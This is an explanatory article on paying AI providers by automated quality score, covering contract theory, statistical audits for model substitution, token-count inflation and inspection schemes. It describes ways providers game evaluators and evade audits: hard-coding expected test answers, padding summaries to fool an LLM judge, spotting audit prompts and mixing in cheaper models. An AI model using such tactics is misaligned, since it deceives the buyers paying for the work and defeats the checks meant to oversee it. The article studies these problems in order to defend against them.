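# Paying for Generated Text by Automated Quality Score, and How Providers Can Game the Metric

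## Why buyers of generated text might pay by score

Large language models are programs that write text. Most organisations that use the strongest ones pay another company to run them, and send it requests over the internet. The company normally charges by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. It could instead charge by quality score, using an automated procedure to grade each answer and setting the price by the grade. The idea comes from the economics of contracts, which deals with customers who can see a result but not the work behind it.

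### A purchase of medical summaries

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, start with the example of a healthcare organisation that wants the most advanced model to summarise its medical notes. Suppose a hospital sends out 100,000 notes a month, each 4,000 tokens long, and gets back summaries of 500 tokens. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50, according to the price list in Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* The month's work would cost $1,300 on Sol and $65 on Luna. A reseller who charges the hospital for Sol but sends every note to Luna keeps the $1,235 difference. One who reroutes only 30% of the notes keeps about $370 and is much less likely to be caught.

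The hospital here is the buyer and the reseller is the provider, a term that also covers a company running its own models. Economists call the buyer the principal and the provider the agent. Model substitution means serving a cheaper model than the one the buyer is paying for. The incentive to do this is a case of moral hazard, the temptation to cut effort or cost when the other party cannot observe it. Pricing per token encourages substitution because the provider's revenue depends on the number of tokens, and the buyer cannot see which model produced them. One bad summary is weak evidence of substitution, since even a good model's output varies from run to run.

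Charging by the token can also reward long-winded answers, and a flat subscription rewards answers that are cheap to produce, as Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *Teaming Up with AI*.

### What an audit can detect

The obvious remedy is to check which model answered, but asking the model does not work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put identity questions to several open models 500 times each. The answers gave the model family and developer but not the size, and a hidden instruction to claim another identity often changed the family and developer given.

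Comparing many answers works better. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin send the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, about ten times each. They compare answers to the same prompt in pairs and count the positions where both have the same token. If answers from the same source agree more than answers from different sources, the two sources probably run different models. To judge whether the gap is large enough to be suspicious, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sources and counts how often a gap at least that large appears by chance.

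In simulations with 25 prompts, this test detected altered versions of a model in a median of 77.4% of trials, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations were watermarking and quantisation, which means storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. The test detected swaps between unrelated models every time. The three researchers then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The test does not reveal the cause, which may be quantisation, a faulty setting or a different model.

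Complete substitution has since become very cheap to detect. Miao and colleagues do it by asking a service to pick a number, letter or colour from a short list, because each model's choices follow a stable pattern that differs from other models'. They tested all 240 possible swaps among 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, asking five questions fifty times each. For every swap, the average p-value, roughly the chance of seeing so large a difference from an honest service, was below 0.005. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced.

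A provider who expects audits can still get round them:

- **Mixing.** Cai and colleagues applied Gao's test to a service that drew 20% of its answers from a quantised copy. It did no better than chance.
- **Recognising the audit.** Fixed test questions are easy to spot, and the provider can send those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one.
- **Choosing a close substitute.** Text classifiers that earlier work had found about 98% accurate at telling different models apart scored around 50%, a coin toss, on a model and its quantised copy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% quantised.

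Miao's test can also falsely reject a service that is running the right model if the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's text) or a sampling setting has changed.

Two stronger checks need the provider's cooperation. A buyer with a reference copy of the model can compare log probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to each possible next token, but many providers do not release them. The provider can also run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that certifies which code and weights are running. In Cai's measurements, this reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load, so the difficulty is getting providers to adopt it.

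The most telling evidence for the hospital comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which audited 24 endpoints, the addresses at which a service offers a particular model, at three unofficial resellers. Eleven of them (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity, which had a 3% false-alarm rate in a controlled trial. On MedQA, a set of questions from the United States medical licensing examination, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the resellers, even though the fingerprint at all three matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. The audit could not establish the cause. A hospital relying on the fingerprint test would have had no warning that it had lost more than half the accuracy.

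For example, a reseller can run the right model with less reasoning than the buyer ordered. Many current models let the customer choose how much the model reasons before answering, and more reasoning uses more tokens. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests for this without a reference copy of the model. The test sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the paid effort and once at low effort. If the reseller treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better. Seven straight wins for the paid effort would then happen by luck only 0.8% of the time, so such a streak is evidence that the reseller is honouring the setting.

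Six of seven commercial resellers failed the audit on at least one model. Of the 20 failures, 9 were downgrades and 11 were upgrades, in which low-effort requests ran at high effort. At one reseller that upgraded requests, a single request cost about five times what an honest competitor charged. This pattern fits the billing, since a reseller paid per request or by subscription gains by using less effort, while one paid per token gains by using more. Seven of the 27 models tested, including top models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were impossible or too expensive to audit, mostly because their low setting does about as well as their high one on puzzles a program can mark.

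### Honest counts do not buy good text

A provider can also run the right model and lie about the number of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider reports four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", which doubles the charge even though the buyer sees the same word.

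Forcing the provider to publish the model's token probabilities only partly helps. It rules out ways of splitting the text into tokens that the model would never have produced, and finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. A simple procedure that breaks up a few tokens and then checks whether the result is plausible overcharged users of a small Llama model by up to 11.2% under loose sampling settings and up to 0.28% under the strictest settings tested. Hidden reasoning is worse because the buyer pays for text they never receive. *Token Inflation* (2026) argues that extra transparency cannot guarantee honest counts while the provider controls the evidence.

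Artola Velasco's group proposes charging by the character. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, the provider would report the more expensive one, so a price that removes this incentive must depend only on the text. Single characters are tokens in the model's vocabulary, so one valid split is character by character. Under any scheme that adds up token prices, the price of a text must then equal the sum of the prices of its characters. To switch, the provider multiplies its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At a quarter of a token per character, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters, and the average profit margin stays the same. Margins on individual answers vary, and some answers, particularly in languages other than English, would lose money.

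This solves the counting problem for text the buyer can see, but it doesn't address the hospital's original worry. The reseller earns the same for a 2,000-character summary from Luna as for one from Sol, and Luna's costs a twentieth as much to produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can also still pad the text, and they leave output quality to other pricing schemes.

### Letting a score set the price

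Saig and colleagues propose one such scheme. The buyer announces a payment rule, or contract, that sets in advance how much each possible score earns. An automated evaluator then reads and scores each output, which determines the payment. The provider may use any model. If the good model earns high scores more often, and the extra payment for those scores covers its higher running cost, it is also the more profitable model. The buyer never has to prove which model wrote a particular summary. The rule also applies to the reseller with the right fingerprint and 37% accuracy, provided the evaluator can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

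Evaluators come in four main kinds.

*Unit tests*, which suit computer code, are small programs that run the generated code on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. A test for a function that sorts a list might supply 3, 1, 2 and check that the result is 1, 2, 3. Saig's group worked out pass-or-fail contracts from two collections of programming problems, MBPP, which has three tests per problem, and HumanEval, which has 7.7 on average.

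*Similarity to a reference* measures how much an output resembles a trusted text, for example by counting the words it shares with a doctor's own summary. It is quick but crude, since "no evidence of fracture" and "evidence of fracture" share three words but have opposite meanings.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores another model's output. In MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks, GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. Saig's group derived a further contract from this benchmark.

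A *rubric* is a written list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. The hospital's rubric might give three points for listing every current drug with its dose, two for recording allergies and one for staying under 300 words.

All four only estimate true quality, which is what the output is worth to the buyer. For the hospital, that might depend on whether the next doctor, reading only the summary, prescribes safely. No program can measure this directly. The buyer can sample it with a held-out check, a test of true quality that the provider can't see or optimise against. For example, a physician could compare fifty randomly chosen summaries with the full notes each month, using criteria the hospital has never disclosed. Checking all 100,000 summaries this way would defeat the purpose of buying them.

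### Cutting costs and gaming the score

A provider paid by score can respond in two ways. One is to cut costs. If the reseller keeps using Luna to save money, the summaries get worse, and its scores and pay fall. The score still reflects quality in this case, so the buyer only has to make the lost pay larger than the saving. It can calculate this if it knows the costs and the two models' score distributions.

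The provider can instead game the score, which means raising it without improving true quality. A programmer can write code that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs and fails on all others. The reseller can add the line "Allergies: reviewed" to every summary, which the judge may wrongly count as recording the allergies. If the judge favors long, confident prose, the provider can easily add an instruction to write that way.

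Gaming damages the contract more than cost-cutting does because it adds an option that Saig and colleagues' model leaves out. In their model, the provider chooses from a known list of text generators, and past data show how often each one earns each score. A provider who games the metric uses something not on the list, a cheap model made to score like the good one. If the scores are similar enough, no payment rule based on those scores alone can separate the two, however much the buyer offers. Larger rewards for high scores, the natural answer to cost-cutting, also make gaming more worthwhile. Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 about monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control.

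A buyer can use the held-out check to tell which of these is happening. If the reseller is merely saving money, the scores and the physician's findings both get worse, but if it is gaming the metric, the scores go up while the physician finds that the summaries have stayed the same or got worse.

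## Turning a score into a payment

Saig and colleagues treat the purchase as a game in which the buyer first publishes a payment rule and the provider then picks a model. The buyer needs to find payments that make the good model the most profitable choice for the provider.

### The pieces of the model

The provider has a list of models ordered by cost. A model's cost is its running cost per token multiplied by the average length of its answers. The evaluator scores every answer on a scale from 1 to m, where m = 2 for a test suite that only passes or fails answers. The quality of a model's answers varies, so each model has a score distribution, which gives the probability of each score.

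The contract sets a payment t(j) for each score j. No payment can be negative, a restriction economists call limited liability. The buyer can withhold money for a bad summary but cannot fine the provider for it.

If model i costs cᵢ per answer and earns score j with probability Fᵢ(j), the provider's expected profit per answer from using it is

profit(i) = Fᵢ(1)·t(1) + … + Fᵢ(m)·t(m) − cᵢ

The provider picks the model with the highest profit. The calculation assumes that in a tie it picks the one the buyer wants, so in practice the buyer has to pay a fraction of a cent more than the calculated amount. The provider can also turn the work down. The economic model usually covers this by including "do nothing" as the first option, at a cost of zero.

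The buyer wants the provider to use the most expensive model on the list, called the target. Many contracts may achieve this, and the buyer can choose the one that minimises the budget (the maximum payment for one answer), the expected pay (the average payment when the provider uses the target), or the variance of the payments. A buyer who would accept any of several good models works out the best contract for each and picks the cheapest.

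### Ten cents a pass

Suppose a cheap model passes a test 50% of the time and costs 1 cent per answer, while the target passes 80% of the time and costs 4 cents. The buyer pays t cents for a pass and nothing for a fail. The provider prefers the target when

0.8t − 4 ≥ 0.5t − 1

which gives t ≥ 10.

| Payment per pass (cents) | Profit with the cheap model | Profit with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
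| 8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

At 10 cents a pass, the buyer pays 8 cents per answer on average. The target model costs 4 cents per answer to run, so the provider makes a profit of 4 cents. At a flat price of 8 cents per answer, the buyer would pay the same, but the provider would use the cheap model, which would earn it 7 cents per answer instead of 4.

The provider could make 4 cents per answer with the cheap model, which costs 1 cent to run and earns 10 cents on the half of its answers that pass. The target model has to be at least as profitable, so half of the buyer's money goes to profit. Fines would remove this profit. If the buyer paid 6 cents for a pass and charged 4 for a fail, a pass would still be worth 10 cents more than a fail, but the average payment would drop to 4 cents, exactly the target's cost. Limited liability rules out such fines. Paying for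 fails doesn't help either, since paying an extra cent for both outcomes raises the profit from either model by a cent and leaves the choice between them unchanged. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) starts from the same fact, that the best contract for a single pass-or-fail answer pays only for success.

The contract also discourages mixing, in which a provider sends a small share of the work to a cheaper model, and which the statistical audits missed. Because each answer earns its own payment, the profit from a mixture is the weighted average of the profits from the models in it. At 12 cents per passing answer, a provider who sends a fifth of the work to the cheap model makes 5.48 cents per answer instead of 5.6.

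The 10 cents also equals the cost gap divided by the total variation distance between the two score distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all scores. The probability of a pass differs by 0.3 (0.8 against 0.5), as does the probability of a fail (0.2 against 0.5), so the distance is half of 0.6, or 0.3. The cost gap is 3 cents, and 3 / 0.3 = 10. If the distance is zero, the two models have the same score distribution, and no payment will get the provider to use the more expensive one. If the distance is 1, their scores never overlap, and the buyer only has to pay enough to cover the cost gap and keep the provider from refusing the work.

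So the models' pass rates affect the price only through the distance between them. If the cheap model passed an easier test 80% of the time and the target passed it 95% of the time, the distance would be 0.15 and the price of a pass would be 20 cents. A noisy evaluator also raises the price, because noise brings the two distributions closer together. The buyer can pay the higher price or pay for a second, more careful evaluation of some answers, which is the approach in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026).

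### When the buyer does not know the costs

The example assumes that the buyer knows what each model costs to run, but providers tend to treat that as a trade secret. Saig and colleagues therefore introduce cost-robust contracts, which require the buyer to know only an upper bound, b, on the difference in cost between the target model and the cheapest model. The contract must make the target the provider's best choice under every set of costs that fits the bound.

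The buyer only has to check the worst case, in which every rival is as cheap as the cheapest model and the target costs b more. If the target wins there, it wins in every other case, because raising a rival's cost or lowering the target's only makes the target more attractive by comparison.

With two models, the buyer overpays only to the extent that its bound is loose. If the buyer knows that the gap in the example is at most 4.5 cents, it has to offer 15 cents a pass (4.5 / 0.3), which averages 12 cents an answer. Both payments rise in proportion to the bound.

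Not knowing the provider's costs becomes more expensive for the buyer when the provider has more models. If there is also a middle model that passes 65% of the time and costs 3 cents, a buyer who knows the costs can still pay 10 cents a pass, since the middle model would earn the provider only 6.5 − 3 = 3.5 cents. A buyer who knows only that no two models' costs differ by more than 3 cents has to allow for the middle model costing as little as 1 cent. The payment per pass, t, must then satisfy 0.8t − 4 ≥ 0.65t − 1, so the buyer has to pay at least 20 cents a pass, twice as much.

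The cost-robust contract needs at most b/a times the lowest budget possible with known costs, where a is the smallest gap between the target's cost and any rival's. Here a is 1 cent and b is 3 cents, so the budget could at most triple, and it actually doubles. The bound is tight, meaning that some settings come arbitrarily close to it. It is of little use to a buyer whose target has a close rival that costs nearly as much.

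### The contract as a hypothesis test

The main theorem of Saig and colleagues is that the best cost-robust contract is a statistical hypothesis test multiplied by a sum of money. The test uses a score to decide whether the target or something else wrote an answer. The false positive rate, FP, is how often the test attributes a cheap model's answer to the target. The false negative rate, FN, is how often it fails to recognize the target's own answer. The true positive rate, TP, is 1 − FN.

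Now turn the test into a contract by paying a fixed sum B whenever the verdict is "target". The provider earns B × TP on average with the target and B × FP with the cheap model. The difference has to cover the cost gap:

B × (TP − FP) ≥ b

Write R for the sum of the two error rates, FP + FN. Since TP = 1 − FN, the bracket equals 1 − R, and the smallest sum that works is

B = b / (1 − R)

The expected pay is B × TP. If ρ is the ratio of false to true positives, FP / TP, it works out as

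expected pay = b / (1 − ρ)

In the coding example, a pass counts as the verdict "target". FP is 0.5 and FN is 0.2, so R is 0.7 and the budget is 3 / 0.3 = 10 cents. The ratio ρ is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so the expected pay is 3 / 0.375 = 8 cents. With several rival models, R and ρ must be calculated for the rival that is hardest to distinguish from the target using the test. Adding the 65% model raises R to 0.85 and ρ to 0.8125, so the budget rises to the 20 cents per pass found earlier and the expected pay rises to 16 cents.

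A contract can also be translated into a test. Dividing its payments by the largest one gives each score a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the test returns "target" for that score. Finding the cheapest contract is therefore the same problem as finding the best test. The test with the smallest R gives the lowest budget, and the one with the smallest ρ gives the lowest expected pay.

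For two models, the best test is the one Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out in the 1930s. It returns "target" for every score that the target is more likely to get than the other model, and its two error rates add up to 1 minus the total variation distance. The division of 3 by 0.3 comes from this result.

On a pass-or-fail score, the same contract has the lowest budget, expected pay and variance. With more scores the objectives pull apart. Suppose the evaluator in the example grades each pass as middling or high:

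| Score | Cheap model | Target | Target's probability divided by the cheap model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Middling | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| High | 10% | 30% | 3 |

The contract with the lowest budget still pays 10 cents for any score above low, an average of 8 cents an answer. The contract with the lowest expected pay rewards only the high score, which separates the models best in relative terms. It pays 3 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 15 cents for each high score, an average of 4.5 cents an answer. The provider's profit falls from 4 cents an answer to half a cent, and 70% of the target's answers earn nothing.

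A cautious provider might refuse such terms, as the paper points out, but a large volume of answers removes most of the risk from bad luck. Over 100,000 answers, the provider would earn about $4,500 and spend $4,000. If the scores are independent, luck would typically change its income by only about $22. Misjudging the probabilities is much more dangerous. If the target earned high scores 25% of the time instead of 30%, the provider would lose, on average, a quarter of a cent per answer using the target, but would still make half a cent per answer using the cheap model.

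### When a single cut-off is enough

Both of these contracts have one cut-off and one sum of money, so a purchasing department can explain them easily. They can be this simple because the last column of the table rises from row to row, which means that a higher score is stronger evidence for the target. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. If it holds for every pair of models on the list, the cost-robust contract with the lowest budget pays the full amount above some cut-off and nothing below it. The one with the lowest expected pay has a single positive payment, as in the example.

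If the buyer knows the costs and has more than two models to consider, the property alone does not guarantee that a single cut-off is optimal. The guarantee also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each extra cent of running cost adds less to the chance of clearing the cut-off. Cost-robust contracts do not need this condition because they treat all the rivals as equally cheap.

Without the monotone property, the best contract may pay more for a 6 than for a 7, because the target earns more 6s than its rivals do. Such a clause would be hard to defend to a provider, and it would give the provider an incentive to make good answers slightly worse. A buyer can insist that payments never fall as scores rise, but then it pays more on average.

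The best contract is easy to compute when the payments can take any values, because the problem is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. All the calculations for the 2024 paper took about a minute on a laptop. Limiting the contract to two levels of payment can make it harder to find, because the general problem is then NP-hard.

### An earlier version, for trained classifiers

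*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) first linked budgets to tests. There the buyer is a hospital that orders a classifier, a program that sorts emergency patients into those who need a bed and those who can go home. The provider can secretly save money by training it on fewer labelled examples. The hospital runs the classifier on a validation set, cases whose right answers it knows, and pays according to how many the classifier gets right. For a provider choosing between a small and a large training set, the paper proved the formula above (cost gap divided by total variation distance) and its equivalence to the Neyman-Pearson test. The later work on text extended the result to any number of options, expected pay and unknown costs.

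The 2023 experiments used a database of learning curves, which show how a classifier's accuracy grows with the amount of training data. A contract with a single cut-off was optimal in more than 85% of cases, and restricting the buyer to simple contracts generally raised the budget by less than 1%. Larger validation sets lowered the budget because they distinguish good classifiers from poor ones more reliably.

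A buyer of text can use the same effect by scoring answers in batches. In the 10-cent example, suppose the buyer pays 60 cents for each batch of ten in which at least eight answers pass, and nothing otherwise. The target reaches eight passes in 68% of batches and earns 40.7 cents per batch on average, just above its cost of 40. The cheap model reaches eight in only 5% of batches and loses money. The buyer now pays about 4.1 cents per answer instead of 8, which eliminates almost all of the provider's surplus.

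Batches bring back the problem of mixing, because a provider of text can choose a model for each answer, whereas a classifier answers the whole exam by itself. One cheap answer in ten might not change the result of the batch, so the cut-off has to be set where a single answer often matters. A cut-off of eight passes and a payment of 60 cents discourage swapping, because using the cheap model for one answer saves 3 cents but lowers the expected payment by 5.4 cents. With a cut-off of seven and a payment of 50 cents, the provider would do better to swap. The provider also must not learn the results partway through a batch, because with a cut-off of eight, it has no reason to spend money on the remaining answers once eight have passed or three have failed.

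### Calculations on Llama 2 models

Saig and colleagues computed contracts for Meta's open models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with the largest as the target. The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are much weaker than anything a buyer would choose today, so the results are best read as worked examples. Nobody offered the contracts to a real provider. The estimated costs are about $0.18, $0.24 and $0.64 per million tokens, respectively. They cover only electricity, at 10.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and leave out the price of the chips.

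For programming, the pass rates came from Meta's own paper, *Code Llama* (2023). When the buyer didn't know the provider's costs, the payment for a pass rose by 14.9% on MBPP and 14.7% on HumanEval. The electricity estimates explain most of this increase if the 13-billion-parameter model is the provider's most tempting alternative. That model costs $0.40 less to run than the target, but a buyer who has to assume it costs as little as the smallest model uses a difference of $0.46, about 14% more. The increase in payment would be larger if the 13-billion-parameter model's cost were closer to the target's.

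A pass on MBPP costs the buyer more, even though MBPP is the easier benchmark, because the three models' pass rates are closer together there. A test suite that nearly every current model passes might therefore be useless as an evaluator for setting a price, even if it is excellent for checking that code works. If the target model passed 97% of the time and the cheap model 96%, the buyer would have to pay $3 per pass to offset a 3-cent difference in cost.

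The third calculation used GPT-4's scores on MT-Bench. All the contracts in the table below had to pay at least as much for a higher score as for a lower one. Amounts are in dollars per million tokens.

| Buyer's objective | Expected pay, costs known | Expected pay, costs unknown | Budget, costs known | Budget, costs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected pay | 4.19 | 4.82 | 10.6 | 12.2 |
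| Lowest budget | 4.73 | 5.48 | 6.16 | 6.63 |

The contract with the lowest expected pay rewards only the best answers, and not knowing the costs makes it 15% more expensive. The contract with the lowest budget also had the lowest variance. It pays nothing for the lowest score, a base payment for the scores in between and a bonus for the highest. A single cut-off would have been just as cheap if the judge's scores for these models had the monotone likelihood ratio property, so the scores evidently did not have it.

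The paper reports a 1.7% rise in the lowest budget in its table, its text and the NeurIPS proceedings version. But the budgets printed beside that figure, 6.16 and 6.63, imply a rise of 7.6%. Either figure is small enough to support the paper's view that ignorance of costs adds only modestly to the budget.

The size of the payments is a bigger concern. Even a buyer who knew the costs would pay $4.19 on average for text that took $0.64 of electricity to produce, six and a half times as much. GPT-4's scores barely distinguished the large model from its rivals, which raises the payment for every answer. Under the budget formula, a cost gap of $0.46 and a budget of $6.63 mean that the two error rates of the underlying test add up to about 0.93, while a coin toss would give 1.

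### Where the score distributions come from

All these prices depend on the score distributions, which Saig and colleagues assume both sides know from past data. This assumption is reasonable for a coding benchmark with a wide gap between the models, but the MT-Bench contracts require far more precision than the data can provide.

In the published figures, the contract with the lowest expected pay when costs are unknown pays $12.23 for a top answer and $4.82 on average, so the 70-billion model must have earned the payment on about 39% of its answers. If the difference in income equals the $0.46 cost gap, its closest rival must have earned it on about 36%. MT-Bench has 80 questions of two turns each, or 160 scored answers, so the gap between the models is six answers. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much by chance. Measuring such a gap to within about a percentage point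 would take nearly 5,000 scored answers from each model.

If payments may fall as scores rise, the expected pay drops to $0.92, but the contract then depends on very few answers. It pays $73.40 for a score that the target earned on roughly two of its 160 answers and its closest rival on one. A single different verdict from the judge could double the payment or erase the difference the contract relies on.

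Underestimating the target's pass rate also has very different consequences from overestimating it. In the 10-cent example, the true pass rates are 80% and 50%. A buyer that estimates the target's pass rate at 75% will offer 3 / 0.25 = 12 cents a pass, which overpays by a fifth but still gets the target. If it estimates 85%, it will offer 8.6 cents, and the provider will switch all of its work to the cheap model. The buyer then pays 4.3 cents an answer for text worth much less to it than the text it ordered.

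The experiments with classifiers showed the same sudden drop. Saig and colleagues had the buyer estimate the learning curve from a small pilot sample and extrapolate it to larger training sets. Estimates that were too low reduced the final accuracy only gradually, but when the estimate was even slightly too high, the provider's best response was to train on the smallest data set available. A sensible buyer would therefore lower its estimate of the gap and accept a somewhat higher price to guard against this.

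Past data may also come from text unlike the buyer's. Benchmark prompts are a poor guide to a hospital's notes, and the paper acknowledges that real prompts are much more varied than the ones it used. The buyer could run the models on its own notes before setting prices, but only if it had access to every model the provider might use, including private ones. It would have to repeat this whenever a new model came out. For this reason, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen would like payment schemes that depend less on the details of current models, though their own worked example still assumes that each model's probabilities are known.

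Even with a good sample, the theory requires that no cheaper mixture of other models can reproduce the target model's score distribution. Otherwise, a provider could use that mixture and earn the same pay at lower cost. The target meets this requirement whenever its average score is higher than every other model's, but the buyer can check this only for the models on its list, using their past scores. Gaming changes those scores, so the contract's guarantee holds only while each model's score distribution stays fixed and the buyer knows it.

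## Paying for a second, more careful evaluation

A noisy evaluator raises the price of quality, but an accurate one costs money to run. A buyer can compromise by scoring every answer cheaply and paying for a closer look at only some. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that buys code. Compiling the code is almost free but catches only crude faults. A skilled programmer who reads it will find much more, but will charge for the work. Saig and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into "adaptive contracts", in which the first score determines whether the buyer pays for an inspection.

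### How an adaptive contract works

The contract states which first scores lead to an inspection. It sets a payment for each first score that doesn't lead to one, and for each combination of first score and inspection result when there is one. The buyer scores the answer for free, inspects it if the contract requires it, and pays. As before, no payment can be negative. The buyer's gain is the value of the answer minus the payment and any inspection cost.

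In the 10-cent example, the target passes a test 80% of the time and the cheap model 50%. Suppose the buyer can run a second, independent test with the same pass rates for 2 cents. The buyer runs it only on answers that pass the first test, and pays only for answers that pass both. The target passes both 64% of the time and the cheap model 25%, so the payment has to be 3 / 0.39 = 7.7 cents.

| Buyer's policy | Average pay (cents) | Average inspection cost (cents) | Total (cents) |
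|---|---|---|---|
| Never inspect | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Inspect answers that pass | 4.9 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Inspect every answer | 4.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 |

Running the second test on failed answers wastes money, since the provider earns nothing for them either way, but testing the passing answers saves the buyer money as long as the test costs less than about 3.8 cents. The saving comes at the expense of the provider, whose profit drops from 4 cents an answer to 0.9.

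### When inspection uses up the value of the deal

Inspection can also cost so much that nothing is left for either side. In an example from Saig and colleagues, a cheap model costs nothing to run and its answers are worthless. A good model costs $1 an answer and its answers are worth $2. The first evaluation always gives both models the same score, but an inspection, which costs $1, always reveals which model wrote the answer.

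If the buyer never inspects, it cannot reward use of the good model, so it gets worthless answers. If it does inspect, it pays $1 for the inspection and $1 to the provider, and the $2 total is what the answer is worth. The provider only covers its costs. The inspection uses up the $1 of value that the buyer could have shared with a provider it trusted.

This can't happen in the standard theory, where the buyer sees the result for free and can offer the provider a fixed share of the value. Garbuz and colleagues note that earlier work proved that such a contract secures at least the total possible gain divided by the number of models.

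### Which contracts a computer can find

Once the buyer has decided which first scores to inspect, finding the best payments is a linear program, as it was for ordinary contracts. Choosing the scores is difficult because ten possible first scores give 1,024 sets to choose from, and fifty give more than a quadrillion.

The search for the best contract is short when there are few models. The best contract needs at most one positive payment for each rival to the target model, and inspecting a score is pointless if no result of the inspection would earn a payment. With three models, the buyer therefore never has to inspect more than two of the possible scores from the first evaluation. If there are ten possible scores, that leaves 56 sets of scores to try instead of 1,024. The search is also short when the evaluations have few possible results.

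The other easy case is when the two evaluations are independent, meaning that for any given model the first score doesn't help predict the inspection result. This is roughly true if the buyer tests a model on two random samples of tasks, but not if the buyer evaluates the same summary twice, because a muddled summary will probably do badly both times. If the evaluations are independent and a higher score is always stronger evidence of a more expensive model, then under the best contract at most one value of the first score can lead to an inspection.

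Outside these cases, the problem is NP-hard, and so is finding a contract whose gain is within any constant factor of the best. In the proof, each cheap model can be detected at only two of the first scores, so the buyer must inspect at least one of the two for every cheap model. Finding the smallest set of scores that catches every cheap model is the vertex cover problem, a well-known hard problem about networks. The search is hard only when there are many models and many first scores, which limits the practical damage. A reseller can choose from about 400 models on the marketplace OpenRouter, but a buyer with a five-point first score still has only 32 sets of scores to try.

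### Random inspection

The buyer could instead inspect a random share of the answers. In the $2 example, it could inspect half of them, pay $2 for each inspected answer that came from the good model, and pay nothing for all other answers. The provider still earns an average of $1 per answer by using the good model. Inspections cost an average of 50 cents per answer, so the buyer gains 50 cents per answer. If it inspects one answer in a hundred and pays $100 for each inspected answer that came from the good model, it gains 99 cents per answer.

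There is no best contract here, because halving the inspection rate and doubling the prize always saves a little more, but the incentive disappears if the rate falls to zero. Saig and colleagues prove that a similar change improves any contract under which the buyer ever pays for an inspection, provided the buyer can commit to its inspection rates. The buyer lowers the rate and rescales the payments so that the average payment for each model stays the same and only the inspection bill changes. James Mirrlees had derived a similar result for contracts without inspection.

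Nobody would sign these contracts. If one answer in 10,000 is inspected, the buyer would have to be ready to pay $10,000 for an answer worth $2. A provider that writes 100,000 answers would collect only about ten prizes, give or take three.

Either of two restrictions rules out the trick and guarantees that a best contract exists:

- **The buyer cannot commit to an inspection rate.** It fixes only the payments, and decides whether to inspect after seeing the first score. The provider will believe that the buyer inspects half the time only if the buyer has nothing to gain by inspecting more or less often. The payment for an uninspected answer must then equal the inspection cost plus the average payment after an inspection, so a bigger prize makes ordinary answers more expensive too.
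- **Inspection can only lower the pay.** The buyer pays the full amount for an uninspected answer and deducts money if the inspection finds a fault. A huge prize for inspected answers would require an equally huge payment for all the others.

The first restriction suits a provider who cannot check how often the buyer inspects, and the second suits code review, where closer inspection mostly finds bugs. In the $2 example, either one returns the buyer's gain to zero, but random inspection can still help elsewhere. Saig and colleagues construct a case in which the best contract without randomness costs the buyer 6.6 on average, including inspections. Random inspection reduces this to 6.375 if it can only lower the pay, and to 6.315 if the buyer cannot commit to a rate, savings of only 3% and 4%. Even the trick with vanishing rates could not reduce the cost below 6.

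A large buyer may do better to look for a pattern of cheating across many answers. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an auditing scheme in which a provider has to prove how it processed a random sample of requests. The scheme relies on the fact that the sample doesn't need to grow with the total number of requests. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit of one of those requests detects the cheating only 1% of the time, about 3,000 audits have a 95% chance of exposing it, whether the provider handles 100,000 requests or a billion. This assumes that an audit never flags an honest provider, which quality inspections can't guarantee because good models sometimes write bad answers.

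### Paying by length and preference

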